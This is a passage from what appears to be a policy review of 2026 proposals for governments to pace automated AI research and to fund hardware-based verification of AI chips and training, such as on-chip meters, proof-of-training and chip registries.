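Several proposals in 2026 therefore called for government action. On 28 July, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with IFP, include faster development of verification technology among seven areas for action in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They aren't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm. They favour measures that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research never became dangerous, and that would give governments more options if it did.

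Ansari asks governments to fund work on on-chip meters, proof-of-training, FlexHEG and licences enforced by hardware. He warns against passing laws that assume these already work, because unenforceable rules would damage a regulator's credibility. In the meantime, he recommends that countries start agreeing on standards for chip registries, customer checks and hardware security.

His list leaves out some of the most urgent gaps in Amodo's review. Chip controls would take years to reach data centres, but secure re-running servers, reliable tap installation and independent attack tests could improve checks on chips already in use. Companies may pay to prove which model they are running, since customers could value that. They have much less reason to pay for proof that a rival government's inspectors would accept, so public money would probably make the most difference there.
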